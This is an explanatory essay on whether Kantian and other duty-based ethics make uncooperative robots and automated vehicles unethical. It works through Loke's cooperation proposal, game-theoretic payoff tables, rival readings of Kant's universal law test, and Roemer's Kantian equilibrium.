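# Kantian and other duty-based grounds for calling machine behaviour ethical or anti-social

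## What is being claimed when an uncooperative machine is called unethical?

Deontological, or duty-based, ethics is the family of moral theories on which some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than the value of their results. Its central figure is Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that one principle of reason binds every rational being, whatever that being wants. Kant had persons in mind, but now that delivery robots and automated vehicles move among people and one another, some writers have asked whether his ethics, or another theory of duty, also sets a standard for machines. In particular, they ask whether a machine that shares a road, a resource or a network with others ought to cooperate with them.

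Seng Loke, a computer scientist at Deakin University in Australia, thinks machines ought to cooperate even when they belong to different owners and serve different interests (*Designed to Cooperate*, 2021). A firm that runs a whole fleet can engineer its robots to work together, but delivery robots from rival companies may use the same pavement, and two advertising robots may compete for the attention of the same passer-by. City rules can settle some of these conflicts, but Loke wants machines to do more than obey the rules. He thinks a machine should try cooperation first and consider alternatives only if that runs into problems. Robots from different makers would fall into single file where a walkway narrows, warn each other of hazards, and help one that has broken down. He compares this to privacy-by-design, the practice of building privacy protection into a system from the start.

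*Designed to cooperate* says that a machine that uses shared public space and does not cooperate is "not only anti-social but not behaving ethically". The abstract still included these words when the journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper as a commentary in 2022.

Much of the support for cooperative machines is practical. Vehicles that help each other find parking can each benefit, and vehicles that coordinate their routes at junctions can all arrive earlier. These benefits give an owner reason to want a cooperative machine, but they don't by themselves make an uncooperative one unethical. Loke draws on two different ideas from Kant to support that ethical claim.

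### A rule and a question

One is the rule "Cooperate", which Loke suggests is a good candidate for a principle that everyone could follow. He would build it into machines as a default that applies whenever cooperation is possible and appropriate.

The other is a way of deciding. Loke would have a machine ask what action it would want all the machines to take, whereas an ordinary self-interested machine works out its best action given what the others are doing. We can call Loke's question the K-question, with K for Kant. Loke borrows the idea from the economist John Roemer's theory of cooperation. The answer depends on the situation. It might be "keep left" on a crowded walkway and "leave when the battery is four-fifths full" at a charging station.

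In the rule, "cooperate" has roughly its dictionary sense of working together toward a shared aim, but in the question it means doing whatever one would want everybody to do, which might sometimes be to leave each other alone. The two meanings usually agree, and a numerical example helps show when they don't.

### Two games

Game theorists represent a situation like this as a table of payoffs. In each cell below, the first number is machine A's payoff and the second is machine B's.

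The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of these tables. Suppose two vehicles from rival firms can each report or withhold the locations of free parking spaces they pass. Reporting slightly disadvantages the vehicle that does it and helps only the other vehicle.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so two machines that each do the best they can for themselves get 1 apiece when they could have had 3 apiece by cooperating.

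In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A traffic version might be two lorries that save fuel by driving in close convoy. A lorry that waits at the meeting point loses time if the other never comes.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, A has no reason to let B down if B is going to turn up, since A gets 4 from hunting stag with B and 3 from hunting hare. A would hunt hare only out of doubt about B. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability x, hunting stag is worth 4x to A and hunting hare is worth 3, so A should hunt stag only if x is above three-quarters. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because defecting leaves A better off however sure A is that B will cooperate.

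The K-question gives the cooperative answer in both games because it compares only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike (3 against 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, 4 against 3 in the stag hunt). But a machine that goes for the hare in the stag hunt may just be cautious, and would cooperate if it had a reliable signal from its partner. A machine that defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma takes 5, leaves the other with 0, and would do the same with perfect information. The word "unethical" therefore fits the defector better, if it fits either machine.

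Loke's own illustration is the stag hunt. He writes the payoffs as letters, with p for hunting the stag together, q for the hare and r for hunting the stag alone, where p is greater than q and q is greater than r. He also considers the case where p is less than q, in which his two principles give different answers. Suppose the value of the joint stag in the table falls from 4 to 2. The answer to the K-question is now the hare, since anyone would rather that all the hunters had 3 than that all had 2. A machine with a plain rule to cooperate would still hunt the stag and draw its partner into a worse result. Loke's default rule can avoid this because it applies only where cooperation is appropriate. But something has to determine what is appropriate, and if the K-question does that, the rule adds nothing.

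Loke raises several doubts himself. A machine disposed to cooperate may come off worse when it meets one that, through a fault or malice, does not reciprocate; this outcome is the 0 in both tables. He also distinguishes rational from ethical cooperation. He says that cooperating is rational in his scenarios, and that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, might call it ethical too. He leaves to future work other situations, in which cooperating might be ethical but disadvantage the one who does it. This is quite a large gap, because where cooperation benefits every participant, self-interest plus a little trust will produce it without a Kantian duty. A duty would matter where cooperating brings a disadvantage, and at least one of Loke's own examples is of this kind, since the robots that go in single file to leave room for pedestrians may lengthen their own journeys.

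He is also unsure whether the K-question works in a mixed group of machines and humans, since a machine might not be able to answer it adequately. He grants that no set of tests could cover every situation a robot might meet, which is a problem for his proposal that cities certify robots as cooperative before releasing them.

### Kant's terms

Kant judges an action by the principle behind it, which he calls a maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the standard form of a maxim: I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E. "Cooperate" is not yet a maxim, because it names a kind of act but leaves out the circumstances and the purpose. A cooperative maxim might be "When I meet another robot in a narrow passage, I will give way so that we both get through." An uncooperative one might be "When I meet another robot in a narrow passage, I will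 keep going so that it has to stop and I arrive sooner."

Most commands of reason are hypothetical, meaning they bind only someone who has adopted a certain goal. "Leave by six", for example, binds someone who means to catch the half-past-six train. A categorical imperative binds a rational being regardless of its goals. Kant thought there was exactly one, and that it could take several forms. In its first form, the formula of universal law, it tells us to follow only those maxims that we could also will everyone to follow as a law. *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) calls this the general formula for judging actions.

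The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, presents Kant's universal law test as a procedure. The agent states the maxim, then recasts it as a law of nature that everyone in those circumstances necessarily follows. The agent then asks whether acting on the maxim is even conceivable in such a world and, if it is, whether they could rationally will to do so.

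A maxim can fail at two stages. Kant's example of failure at the stage of conceiving is a man who needs money and plans to borrow it by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would get him nothing. He has to imagine a world in which promises both work and cannot work, which Kantians call a contradiction in conception.

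The other kind of failure is a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a prosperous man who takes nothing from anyone but declines to help people in hardship. Kant admits that a world of such people is conceivable and that the human race could survive in it. But the man cannot will such a world, because he will sometimes need help himself, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting it.

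A contradiction in conception yields a perfect duty, which forbids or requires a definite act, as in the duty never to make a lying promise. A contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty, which requires a person to adopt an end, such as helping others, and to act on it sometimes and to some extent, but leaves open when and how. For machines that share a road, a perfect duty to cooperate would condemn every refusal to give way, while an imperfect one would condemn only a machine, or an owner, with a policy of never helping.

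It also matters for Loke's rule that passing the whole test makes a maxim only permissible, and that duties come from maxims that fail. Showing that everyone could follow the principle "cooperate" therefore shows only that cooperating is allowed, which hardly anyone doubted. To call the uncooperative machine unethical on Kantian grounds, one has to show that the uncooperative maxim breaks down when everyone acts on it.

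Kant also states this law as the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means the capacity to set and pursue ends by reason. The formula allows people to use one another. A passenger uses a taxi driver, for example, but the driver has agreed to the trip and the fare. The victim of the false promise cannot have agreed to what the borrower is really doing. Kant counts beings without reason as things, with value only as means, so under this formula one robot does not wrong another by shoving past it. Any wrong would be to people, such as the pedestrians or the customers waiting for a parcel.

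In 1797, twelve years after the *Groundwork*, Kant's *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* divided duties differently, into duties of right and duties of virtue. An outside lawgiver can impose duties of right, but not duties of virtue, because these concern the ends a person adopts, and no legislature can make anyone adopt an end. A city can order firms to have their robots give way at crossings, for example, but it cannot order the owners to care whether other people get home. Duties of right seem to suit machine conduct because they govern outward dealings between parties, whatever the motive, but Kant also says that no relation of right holds between human beings and beings that have neither rights nor duties, because such beings lack reason and cannot put anyone under an obligation. Kant sorts duties by several overlapping pairs, each supposed to cover all duties, and Marcus Willaschek's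 *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics of Morals* argues that he never made them into one consistent system.

Kant distinguishes between acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty, and the distinction matters for machines. His example is a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer, even a child, the same price as everybody else. Duty requires this, but the shopkeeper does it to keep his trade, so Kant says his honesty has no moral worth. Kant worries that such a person's good conduct is a matter of luck, since it lasts only as long as duty and advantage coincide. A machine whose only aim is its owner's return would be like this shopkeeper. It would cooperate in a stag hunt with a partner it trusts, because cooperating brings the higher return, but it would defect in a prisoner's dilemma, because there defecting brings the higher return.

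### Outcome, conduct and fault

Suppose two delivery robots from different firms meet head-on where scaffolding has narrowed the pavement. Neither backs up, so a man pushing a pram has to step into traffic to get round them. Someone who says the robots behaved unethically could mean any of several things.

Calling an uncooperative machine unethical could mean that the outcome is bad. It is, but it would be just as bad if a fallen tree had blocked the way instead of the robot. Loke's evidence about parking and congestion mostly supports claims of this sort, namely that people lose time and space when machines fail to cooperate. Such claims depend on a view about which outcomes are worse than others, and the only fact about the robot they depend on is that it was among the causes.

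Calling an uncooperative machine unethical could mean that its conduct breaks a standard, such as a rule that whoever reaches a narrow stretch second must wait. This claim requires a standard and some reason to think it has authority over what robots do, but it doesn't require looking inside the robot. The shopkeeper is again an example. He breaks a rule of fair dealing if he overcharges the child, whatever he is thinking, and he keeps the rule if he charges the proper price, even though his motive earns him no credit. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, relies on a similar distinction between conduct and motive to argue that AI systems can be aligned with Kantian requirements without being moral agents.

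Or it could mean that the robot is at fault and deserves blame. This is a much stronger claim, because only a moral agent, a being that can have duties and answer for them, can be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this claim outright on Kant's behalf, listing AI systems with infants, hurricanes and calculators as things that cannot act morally or immorally. On this view, any fault in the scaffolding case lies with the people who built the robots or sent them out. The view also raises a problem for the claim about conduct, at least in its moral version. If a robot cannot act immorally, the standard it broke was a traffic rule, an engineering specification, or a moral standard that applies to its makers.

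An uncooperative machine may cause a bad outcome, break a rule, or act in a way that someone is to blame for, and almost any combination of these is possible. Two polite robots may each wait for the other to go first and block the pavement for ten minutes, which is a bad outcome even though neither broke the rule about waiting. A robot that barges through breaks that rule but may happen to clear a jam. If a robot breaks the rule because its sensor is faulty, perhaps nobody is to blame.

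Loke writes that it would be ethical to design machines to cooperate, which is an unsurprising claim about designers. He also writes that cooperating is one aspect of the machines themselves behaving ethically, which is a claim about the machines' conduct. He never says that a robot deserves blame. The fairest reading seems to be that he thinks an uncooperative machine breaks a moral standard, and looks to Kant for that standard. But Kant's test applies to maxims, which are principles that a will adopts, and it is far from clear that a delivery robot has any. Programmers can write a rule into the robot, but this may only record a maxim of theirs rather than give the robot one.

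### "Anti-social"

The other half of Loke's charge, "anti-social", is also ambiguous. It can describe a machine that breaks norms others rely on, which we can establish by observation. If pedestrians and robots on a certain street keep left and plan their movements accordingly, a robot that weaves about is anti-social in this sense, as a person would be. The word can also be a moral charge that the machine wrongs those others, or at least does something it ought not to do.

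People easily move from saying that a machine broke a norm others rely on to calling it unethical, because most such norms are worth keeping, though some are not. Suppose the residents of a street hold parking spaces for their friends, and everyone who lives there counts on it. An automated car from elsewhere that parks in an empty space breaks a norm the residents rely on, and they will be annoyed, but it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged them. To call the behaviour unethical, one has to show that the newcomer was obliged to follow the norm.

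Loke draws on the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, whose theory of morality as cooperation predicts that people will regard behaviour that solves a problem of cooperation as morally good. Loke tentatively infers that we can in some way view cooperative machines as moral machines. But Curry's prediction is about what people will regard as good. It may well be true, and it would explain why passers-by find an obstructive robot rude and even wicked, but it would not settle whether they are right. It also matters whose problem the cooperation solves. If two firms agree to run their fleets side by side to save time for both, the fleets are cooperating with each other, but the pedestrians they crowd into the road have good reason to call them anti-social.

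## Does the categorical imperative require cooperation?

Kantian duties come from maxims that fail the universal-law test, so there is a duty to cooperate only if a maxim of refusing to cooperate fails it. Much of the later argument about cooperation starts from the version of the test in Korsgaard's *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985). That version is easiest to follow with Kant's example of the lying promise.

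The borrower states his maxim, including its purpose: "To get ready money, I will promise to repay a loan, though I know I can't." He then imagines a world in which everyone who wants ready money does the same, as the standard procedure, and asks whether he could still get money this way. He couldn't, because lenders wouldn't believe him. He intends to get money by a false promise while willing a world in which false promises get nobody any money, which Korsgaard calls a practical contradiction. The maxim has to include the purpose because the test is whether the agent could still achieve it. The actions that fail are those that work only because most people don't do them.

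### What kind of contradiction?

Korsgaard defends this practical reading against two rivals. On the logical reading, universal false promising is inconceivable because the practice of promising would die out, leaving the borrower no promise to make. On the teleological reading, acts and instincts have natural purposes, or a place in a harmonious system of human purposes, and a bad maxim would defeat these if everyone adopted it. For example, promises serve to create trust, and they would stop doing so if everyone made false ones.

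The lying promise fails on all of these readings, but they give different results for acts that don't depend on a practice. Korsgaard considers a mother who kills any baby that cries at night more than average so that she can get enough sleep. Every mother could do this, so there is no contradiction on the logical reading. The teleological reading has a different weakness, which is that a man contemplating suicide may not care whether the instinct of self-preservation does its job, and then it's hard to see what he contradicts by willing that it fail.

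The practical reading rules out at least some violence. A man who would murder his rival for a job has to imagine everyone who wants a job doing the same, and then he could not count on living to keep his own. But Korsgaard admits that this reading doesn't easily rule out killing from hatred, since the killer gets what he wants however many others do the same.

Her main argument for the practical reading is that Kant's theory already includes this kind of contradiction. Kant holds that anyone who wills an end also wills, so far as he is rational, the necessary means within his power. The borrower violates the same principle, because he wills an end together with a world in which his chosen means won't produce it. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, replies that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text.

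In 2017 the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld proposed that the contradiction lies between willing a maxim as one's own and willing it as a law for everyone. Kant's formula tells us to act on a maxim that we can "at the same time" will as a law. Most commentators treat those four words as dispensable, but Kleingeld takes them to mean that a person must be able to will both simultaneously. The borrower wills that he get money by a false promise, and he also wills a world in which nobody gets money that way, so he contradicts himself in the ordinary sense of willing something and its opposite. His plan would fail in that world, which explains why he can't will both, but on her account the failure isn't itself the contradiction. *Defending the Traditional Interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* (2019) defends the older readings against her and several others.

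Korsgaard and Kleingeld both depart from the logical reading, and for cooperation this matters more than the difference between them. Both allow that a person may be unable to will that everyone follow a plan, even if everyone could follow it.

### Defecting against one partner

In the earlier parking example, two vehicles from rival firms can each report or withhold free spaces. Each gets 3 if both report and 1 if both withhold. If only one withholds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. To apply the categorical imperative to the vehicle that withholds, we need its maxim, or its owner's, and there is more than one candidate.

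Suppose the owner's maxim is "To get 5 rather than 3, I will use the other vehicle's reports and send none." If everyone adopts it, there are no reports to use and each vehicle gets 1. The maxim achieves its aim only if the other side does not adopt it, so universalizing it produces a practical contradiction, much like Kant's example of the lying promise.

But suppose the maxim is "To make sure I don't end up with 0, I will send no reports." If everyone does this, each vehicle again gets 1, so the owner achieves the purpose and the maxim passes. The maxim "I will withhold, so as to do as well as I can given what the other does" also passes, because withholding is still the owner's best reply when the other vehicle withholds too.

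Braham and van Hees (2012), in *Constructing the Formula of Universal Law*, show that a maxim of always playing an equilibrium strategy and aiming at an equilibrium outcome passes their formal version of Kant's test. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone, and mutual defection is the only one in the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, a maxim fails if there is some situation in which people can't all act on it, or in which they can but the agent then misses the outcome he intended. The equilibrium maxim passes because the agent gets the outcome he aimed at when everyone follows it. They give ethical egoism, the view that each person should pursue his own interest, as an example of what passes. They leave open whether their version of the test is too weak or Kant's test doesn't do what he wanted.

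### White's negative answer

The economist Mark White argues in *Kantian Ethics and the Prisoners' Dilemma* (2009) that Kant's theory contains no specific duty to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. He repeats the argument in *Kantian Ethics, Economics, and Decision-Making*, a chapter of his book *Kantian Ethics and Economics*. He disputes the common assumption, which he finds in the economist Amartya Sen among others, that Kantian players would automatically cooperate.

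White begins with the formula of universal law. He finds no contradiction in conception, since everyone can obviously defect, and players of the game do badly because they do. He then considers whether a rational being can will that everyone defect. He grants that nobody can rationally will universal indifference to suffering, but he doesn't see what universal defection would conflict with unless the game threatens serious harm. Universal defection leaves both players worse off than they might have been, but that doesn't make willing it contradictory.

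Sen had pointed out that the only universal law either prisoner would like is one on which everyone refuses to confess. White replies that this confuses liking with willing. A person may much prefer a world in which everyone gets 3 to one in which everyone gets 1, but Kant's question is whether he can will the second world without conflict, and a preference doesn't settle that. (Loke's K-question, which asks what a machine would want all the machines to do, invites the same reply.)

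White's argument about conception relies on the logical reading. On Korsgaard's reading, the owner who means to get 5 runs into a contradiction, even though two silent vehicles are conceivable. So White hasn't shown that every maxim of defection passes, but he is right that some do, and that is enough to rule out a general duty to cooperate in games with this structure.

The formula of humanity forbids treating people merely as means. White takes this to rule out coercion and deception, because the victim of either cannot agree to what is happening. A defector does neither, since each player knows the rules and payoffs and chooses freely. Each could also rationally assent to the other's pursuit of self-interest while hating the result. White compares the defector to a firm that cuts its prices and takes customers from a competitor. The competitor loses money, but the firm has not used it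 merely as a means.

This seems right about the game as economists define it, with full information on both sides, but it is less reassuring about actual machines. The payoff table leaves out what the players have led each other to expect. If a firm whose vehicles send no reports has let people believe that they do, and the other firm's vehicles send reports because of that belief, the first firm is deceiving someone, and the formula of humanity condemns that.

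Under another of Kant's formulas, we should act as if we were lawmakers in a kingdom of ends, an ideal community where everyone's purposes fit together. Two vehicles that get 1 each when they could have had 3 each fall short of this ideal. But White says that this formula isn't for judging particular maxims, and it is hard to derive from it what one player should do in one game.

If the players promise each other beforehand that they will cooperate, each has a perfect duty to keep the promise, for the same reason that the borrower has a duty not to lie. A player can protect himself by promising to cooperate on condition that the other makes the same promise. White points out that nobody has a duty to make the promise, and that because anyone can say the words, the promise reassures the other player only if he has reason to think the speaker keeps promises. Kantians who know each other to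 be Kantians can therefore escape the dilemma by promising to cooperate.

Another reason to be glad that the general duty fails is that a duty to cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma would require some firms to join cartels. White's own examples of these games include competition among a few large firms, where "cooperation" would mean keeping prices high at the customers' expense.

### What a duty of mutual aid would demand

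That leaves the imperfect duty to help others. In the table, reporting a parking space lowers a vehicle's own payoff by 1 or 2 and raises the other's by 3 or 4, so it is a way of helping. White concedes that it may be kind, even virtuous. But an imperfect duty doesn't require any particular sacrifice, and Kant says nobody has to give so much that he comes to need help himself.

How much freedom this leaves depends on a dispute among Kant's readers, which *Kant on Imperfect Duties* describes. The "rigorist" interpretation forbids a person to pass up a chance to help merely to pursue some interest of his own unrelated to morality. The "latitudinal" interpretation, which the article defends from Kant's texts, sometimes allows this. The rigorist interpretation would come close to requiring cooperation, since the owner's only reason for withholding the report is to save a point or two. If the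 latitudinal interpretation is correct, an owner may withhold its vehicles' parking reports and help people in other ways.

The duty of aid, though imperfect, still has some force, since a firm that configured its machines to ignore every breakdown, blocked doorway and fallen cyclist would have a policy of never helping. An imperfect duty also does not always give way to a perfect one. White imagines a woman who has promised to drive a friend to a blind date and on the way sees a man whose wife is in labour. Keeping the promise is a perfect duty and helping the man is an imperfect one, but most people would think she should stop. So the duty of aid may sometimes require a definite act, when the need is great and the agent is the one on the spot, though the need for a parking space is not usually that great.

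### A thousand fishers

Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, defends a more positive answer, using a many-person dilemma. Pollution from fishing boats has begun to reduce the catch in a lake, and a thousand fishers agree to help clean it. One of them reasons that if enough of the others do their part, the fish will survive without his help, and if too few do, the fish will die whatever he does. Since his work would be wasted either way, he concludes that he should stay at home.

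Wieland assumes that the fisher has his facts right and that no single person's work decides whether the fish population recovers. This makes the case harder than the one with two vehicles, where a defector lowers its partner's payoff by 3 or 4. Nobody can point to a loss that this fisher caused, so if he does wrong, it must be for some reason other than harm. The fishers have also given their word, which on White's account already creates a perfect duty, but Wieland's argument does not depend on the agreement.

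The fisher's maxim, "To enjoy my life, I will not help clean the lake," fails Korsgaard's test. If everyone acts on it, the fish die, and the fisher loses his living and can no longer enjoy his life. He is assuming that other people will help clean it, and so he makes an exception of himself. He is free riding, because he benefits from the others' work without doing his share.

The fisher's purpose may be only to avoid unnecessary work. In a world where everyone stays at home, he still avoids the work, so this maxim seems to pass the test. Wieland answers that the fisher also cares about the lake, perhaps without thinking about it, and much more than he cares about a free day. The test has to count every relevant interest the agent has, including those he hasn't put into words.

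This answer is less secure than it looks. Korsgaard insists that the thwarted purpose be the one in the maxim or a condition of achieving it, because otherwise the results would vary with whatever else each person happened to want. The fisher plausibly needs an income to enjoy his life, so his first maxim fails on her terms too. But if every interest counts, the cautious owner who withheld reports to avoid getting 0 also fails, since that owner would rather have 3 than 1. Applying the test is then close to asking which universal practice a person would prefer, which is the move from willing to liking that White objected to in Sen.

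Wieland's argument also depends on the fisher wanting a clean lake. If he has another way of making a living and doesn't care about the fish, he can stay at home without contradiction. In a companion paper, *Cooperation* (2024), Wieland applies the argument to energy use and the climate, and adds that people who don't share the preference for collective success must still cooperate for the sake of others.

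Maike Albertzart also defends a Kantian duty to contribute, but she starts from the needs of other people. Wieland explains that on his view you shouldn't leave others to solve your own problems, while on hers you shouldn't leave them to solve other people's problems. If one of the fishers takes an office job in town, Wieland's original argument no longer applies to that fisher, but Albertzart's might, because the families on the shore still need the fish and somebody has to help them.

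Albertzart bases her answer on imperfect duties, so it is as loose as they are. Ananiev (2023), in *Imperfect duties in current debates*, argues that we can judge whether someone has met an imperfect duty only by looking at his whole life. A man who never cleans the lake may give generously to the hospital. Judged that way, Ananiev thinks, people are overwhelmingly unlikely to violate an imperfect duty just by taking part in some collective harm. If Ananiev is right, Albertzart's approach can establish that the office worker ought to help people, but not that he ought to help clean the lake.

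### Tennis on Sunday morning

The most serious objection to the positive answer is that the same reasoning would condemn harmless acts. T. M. Scanlon's example is a person whose maxim is "To avoid waiting for an empty court, I will play tennis on Sunday morning." If everyone who wanted to avoid waiting played then, the courts would be packed and nobody would avoid it. This is the same kind of practical contradiction as the fisher's, yet there's nothing wrong with playing tennis while other people are in bed.

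Barbara Herman adds that she chooses her driving route by noticing where others don't like to go, and sees films at six because the crowds come at eight. Many ordinary choices similarly depend on other people choosing differently. In Wieland's terms, these are cases of innocent coordination, and he needs the test to separate them from free riding.

Allen Wood thinks the categorical imperative's universalization test can't explain why free riding is wrong. Many harmless actions succeed only because most people act otherwise, so that can't be what makes free riding wrong. To object to a fisher who leaves the cleaning to others, Wood says, we must already believe in a definite duty that everyone ought to comply with, such as a duty to do one's share. If he is right, the objection rests entirely on that duty, and we would have to find grounds for it outside the test.

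Thomas Pogge's repair is to suppose that everyone who wants to play on Sunday morning does so, instead of supposing that everyone plays. Since most people would rather do something else, the courts stay fairly empty and the tennis player's maxim passes. But this test also lets in much worse maxims, such as "To avoid working, I will keep a slave." Many people don't want to own slaves because they think slavery is wrong, so a world in which everyone who wants a slave takes one might contain few slaveholders, and this maxim might pass too.

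Pogge therefore adds that we should imagine people without their moral scruples. Many of them would then take slaves, and the would-be slaveholder might well become a slave himself, so his maxim fails. The fishers would stay at home too, while the late sleepers would still be in bed on Sunday. This gives the right results, but Wieland points out that we would have to know a lot to use it, including how many people would keep slaves if they saw nothing wrong with it. Some might refrain for reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

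Richard McCarty would rewrite the maxim instead. Tennis clubs have rules about waiting, so the player really intends to play or wait his turn, and everyone can do that at once. This removes any logical contradiction but not the practical one, because his purpose was to avoid waiting, and he would have to wait if everyone turned up on Sunday.

Adding conditions to a maxim can let wrong acts pass Kant's test as well as harmless ones. If the tennis player goes to the club "when most others don't", everyone can act on his maxim and he still gets a court. But a slaveholder can also say that he will take a slave when others don't enslave him. To prevent this, Wieland considers a rule that a maxim may mention what other people do only if this shows how the agent means to achieve his purpose, and not if it is there just to avoid a contradiction. The slaveholder's condition fails this rule, but the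 fisher could have one that passes. He could say that he will stay at home only when enough others are cleaning, which honestly describes how he means to have both his free day and his fish.

### What the others would prefer

Wieland's own solution makes the maxim depend on what other people *prefer*, whatever they do. His tennis player will play on Sunday morning unless too many others would also like to play then. His fisher will stay at home whether or not the others would like to do the same. Either of them could have had the opposite attitude, which gives four maxims.

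| Maxim | If everyone adopts it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Play on Sunday unless too many others want to | Players spread out and find courts | Passes |
| Play on Sunday whatever others want | Packed courts | Fails |
| Skip the cleaning whatever others want | Polluted lake | Fails |
| Skip the cleaning only if enough others like doing it | Clean lake | Passes |

The maxims that fail all show indifference to other people. Wieland therefore accepts that a tennis player who would take the court no matter how many others wanted it acts wrongly, even if nobody else is awake. He also accepts that a fisher may stay at home if the others have turned the cleaning into an enjoyable contest, provided he would otherwise have helped. But hardly anyone likes the burdens of cooperation, so a fisher who is sensitive to what the others want will nearly always find that he should help.

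Making one's conduct depend on others' preferences partly means that one would have acted differently if those preferences had been different, and it also takes some effort to find out what they are. Wieland bases this on Kleingeld's account of using people merely as means. Kleingeld imagines a dictator who forces dangerous medical experiments on people, one of whom happens to consent because he thinks the research will benefit humanity. His consent doesn't excuse the dictator, because the dictator would have gone ahead without it.

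The view faces several difficulties, some of which Wieland raises himself. If the other fishers prefer to clean because they think it their duty, a fisher who stays at home could claim to be respecting their preference. Wieland replies that they would still rather not bear the burden of cleaning, and that this preference is the one that counts. A wife may also have grown so used to doing all the housework that she says she prefers it. Her husband must then ask what she really prefers, perhaps what she would want if she hadn't been oppressed. Wieland admits that such questions don't always have clear answers, and requires only that the husband make an honest effort to find out.

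Careers are another hard case. A philosopher relies on others to grow food, and if everyone did philosophy regardless of what others wanted, everyone would starve. More people want to be philosophers than there are posts, so nobody can defer to all of them. Wieland treats this as competition, and borrows from McCarty the idea that a competitor's maxim is to try as hard as he can, which everyone can do. That seems sensible for jobs and races, but we would still need a way to tell a competition from a dilemma like the lake, since a driver who forces his way through a junction may also say that he is only trying his best.

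A more basic difficulty concerns the fisher who stays at home only when enough others are cleaning, whatever they would prefer. Wieland says that this maxim shouldn't pass. Yet he has already granted that the lake would still get clean if everyone adopted it, so the fisher's purpose survives and there is no practical contradiction. The fisher's fault is that he attends to the others' conduct when he should attend to their wishes. That may well be right, but it looks like a moral judgement that we bring to the test, as Wood predicted.

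Wieland presents his view as a Kantian proposal but doesn't claim to find it in Kant. He judges agents' minds more than their conduct. For example, he imagines a flat in which two people enjoy dusting as exercise and a third, Immanuel, does no cleaning. On a rival view, fairness depends on whether the others would also like to avoid the work, so Immanuel is not a free rider. On Wieland's view, he may still be one if he would have left the work to them even if they had hated it.

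### Two navigation systems

The distinction between coordination and free riding applies quite directly to cars. Consider two policies that a company might build into a navigation system. (I.e. the maxims here are the company's; whether the system could have one of its own is a separate question.)

One policy is to choose the road that other drivers avoid. Suppose a thousand cars cross a town each morning. The main road takes 30 minutes. A back road takes 20 minutes when empty and one minute longer for every 40 cars on it. If the system sends every car down the back road, the trip takes 45 minutes, and the plan to save time defeats itself. If it sends cars that way only while there is room, perhaps 200 cars use the back road and arrive in 25 minutes, while nobody takes longer than 30. Every system in town could follow this second policy. It resembles the considerate tennis player's, at least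 if the system shares out the back road with some regard to who needs it and the company has thought about the people who live along it.

The other policy is to use hazard reports from other cars and send none. Suppose that reporting ice or debris lowers a car's payoff by 1, and that the reports raise every car's payoff by 20 as long as at least 100 cars send them. A silent car then gets 20 and a reporting car gets 19. If every car is silent, there are no warnings and each car gets 0. The company's maxim is something like "To have warnings without contributing any, I will read the reports and send none". On Korsgaard's reading, this maxim fails because the reports it relies on would not exist if every company adopted it.

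White could answer that a world where no cars report is conceivable, and that the company may help other road users in another way. His answer would change if the company had joined a scheme whose members promise to report, because not reporting would then break that promise.

A system can stay silent without free riding. If the crews of the city's maintenance vans are glad to report hazards as part of their job, a system might rely on them and send nothing, as long as it would start reporting if they no longer wanted to do all the work. On Wieland's view, this is as innocent as the empty tennis court case. A company might instead have its cars stay silent while at least 100 others are reporting, however much those others resent it, and send reports only when the number falls below 100. Every company could adopt this policy without the warnings disappearing, so there is no contradiction under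 Korsgaard's test, even though the drivers who do the reporting would have good reason to complain.

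## Is "What would I want all of us to do?" Kant's question?

Whether a refusal to cooperate passes Kant's test depends heavily on how the maxim is worded. Loke's K-question seems to avoid this problem, since a machine that uses it needs only a list of possible actions and what would happen if everyone took each one. John Roemer, the economist from whom Loke takes the idea, calls people who choose this way Kantian, and his theory is precise enough for us to check whether they are.

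### Changing alone and changing together

In standard game theory, each player takes what the others do as given and does the best she can. The result is a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

Roemer (2019) says in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* that people often ask the K-question, "What would I want all of us to do?" If all the players arrive at the same answer and act on it, the result is a simple Kantian equilibrium.

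V(x, y) is what a player gets by choosing x when the other player chooses y. Both players choosing x is a Nash equilibrium when V(x, x) is at least V(y, x) for every alternative y, so neither can gain by switching alone. It is a simple Kantian equilibrium when V(x, x) is at least V(y, y) for every y, so neither would gain if both switched to y.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma about parking reports, the Kantian choice is to cooperate, because each vehicle gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. This remains true if the vehicles can choose at random. If each cooperates with probability p, its average payoff is 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², or 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1.

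The player who reasons this way thinks only of her own payoff. Roemer says two people may build a house together because each needs shelter, even if neither cares whether the other gets it. They need a common interest and some trust. When strangers meet once and have no grounds for trust, he thinks the rational choice is the Nash one, not the Kantian one. But he thinks experience and custom often give people grounds for trust, and that many people who recycle when nobody is watching do so because they would like everyone to recycle.

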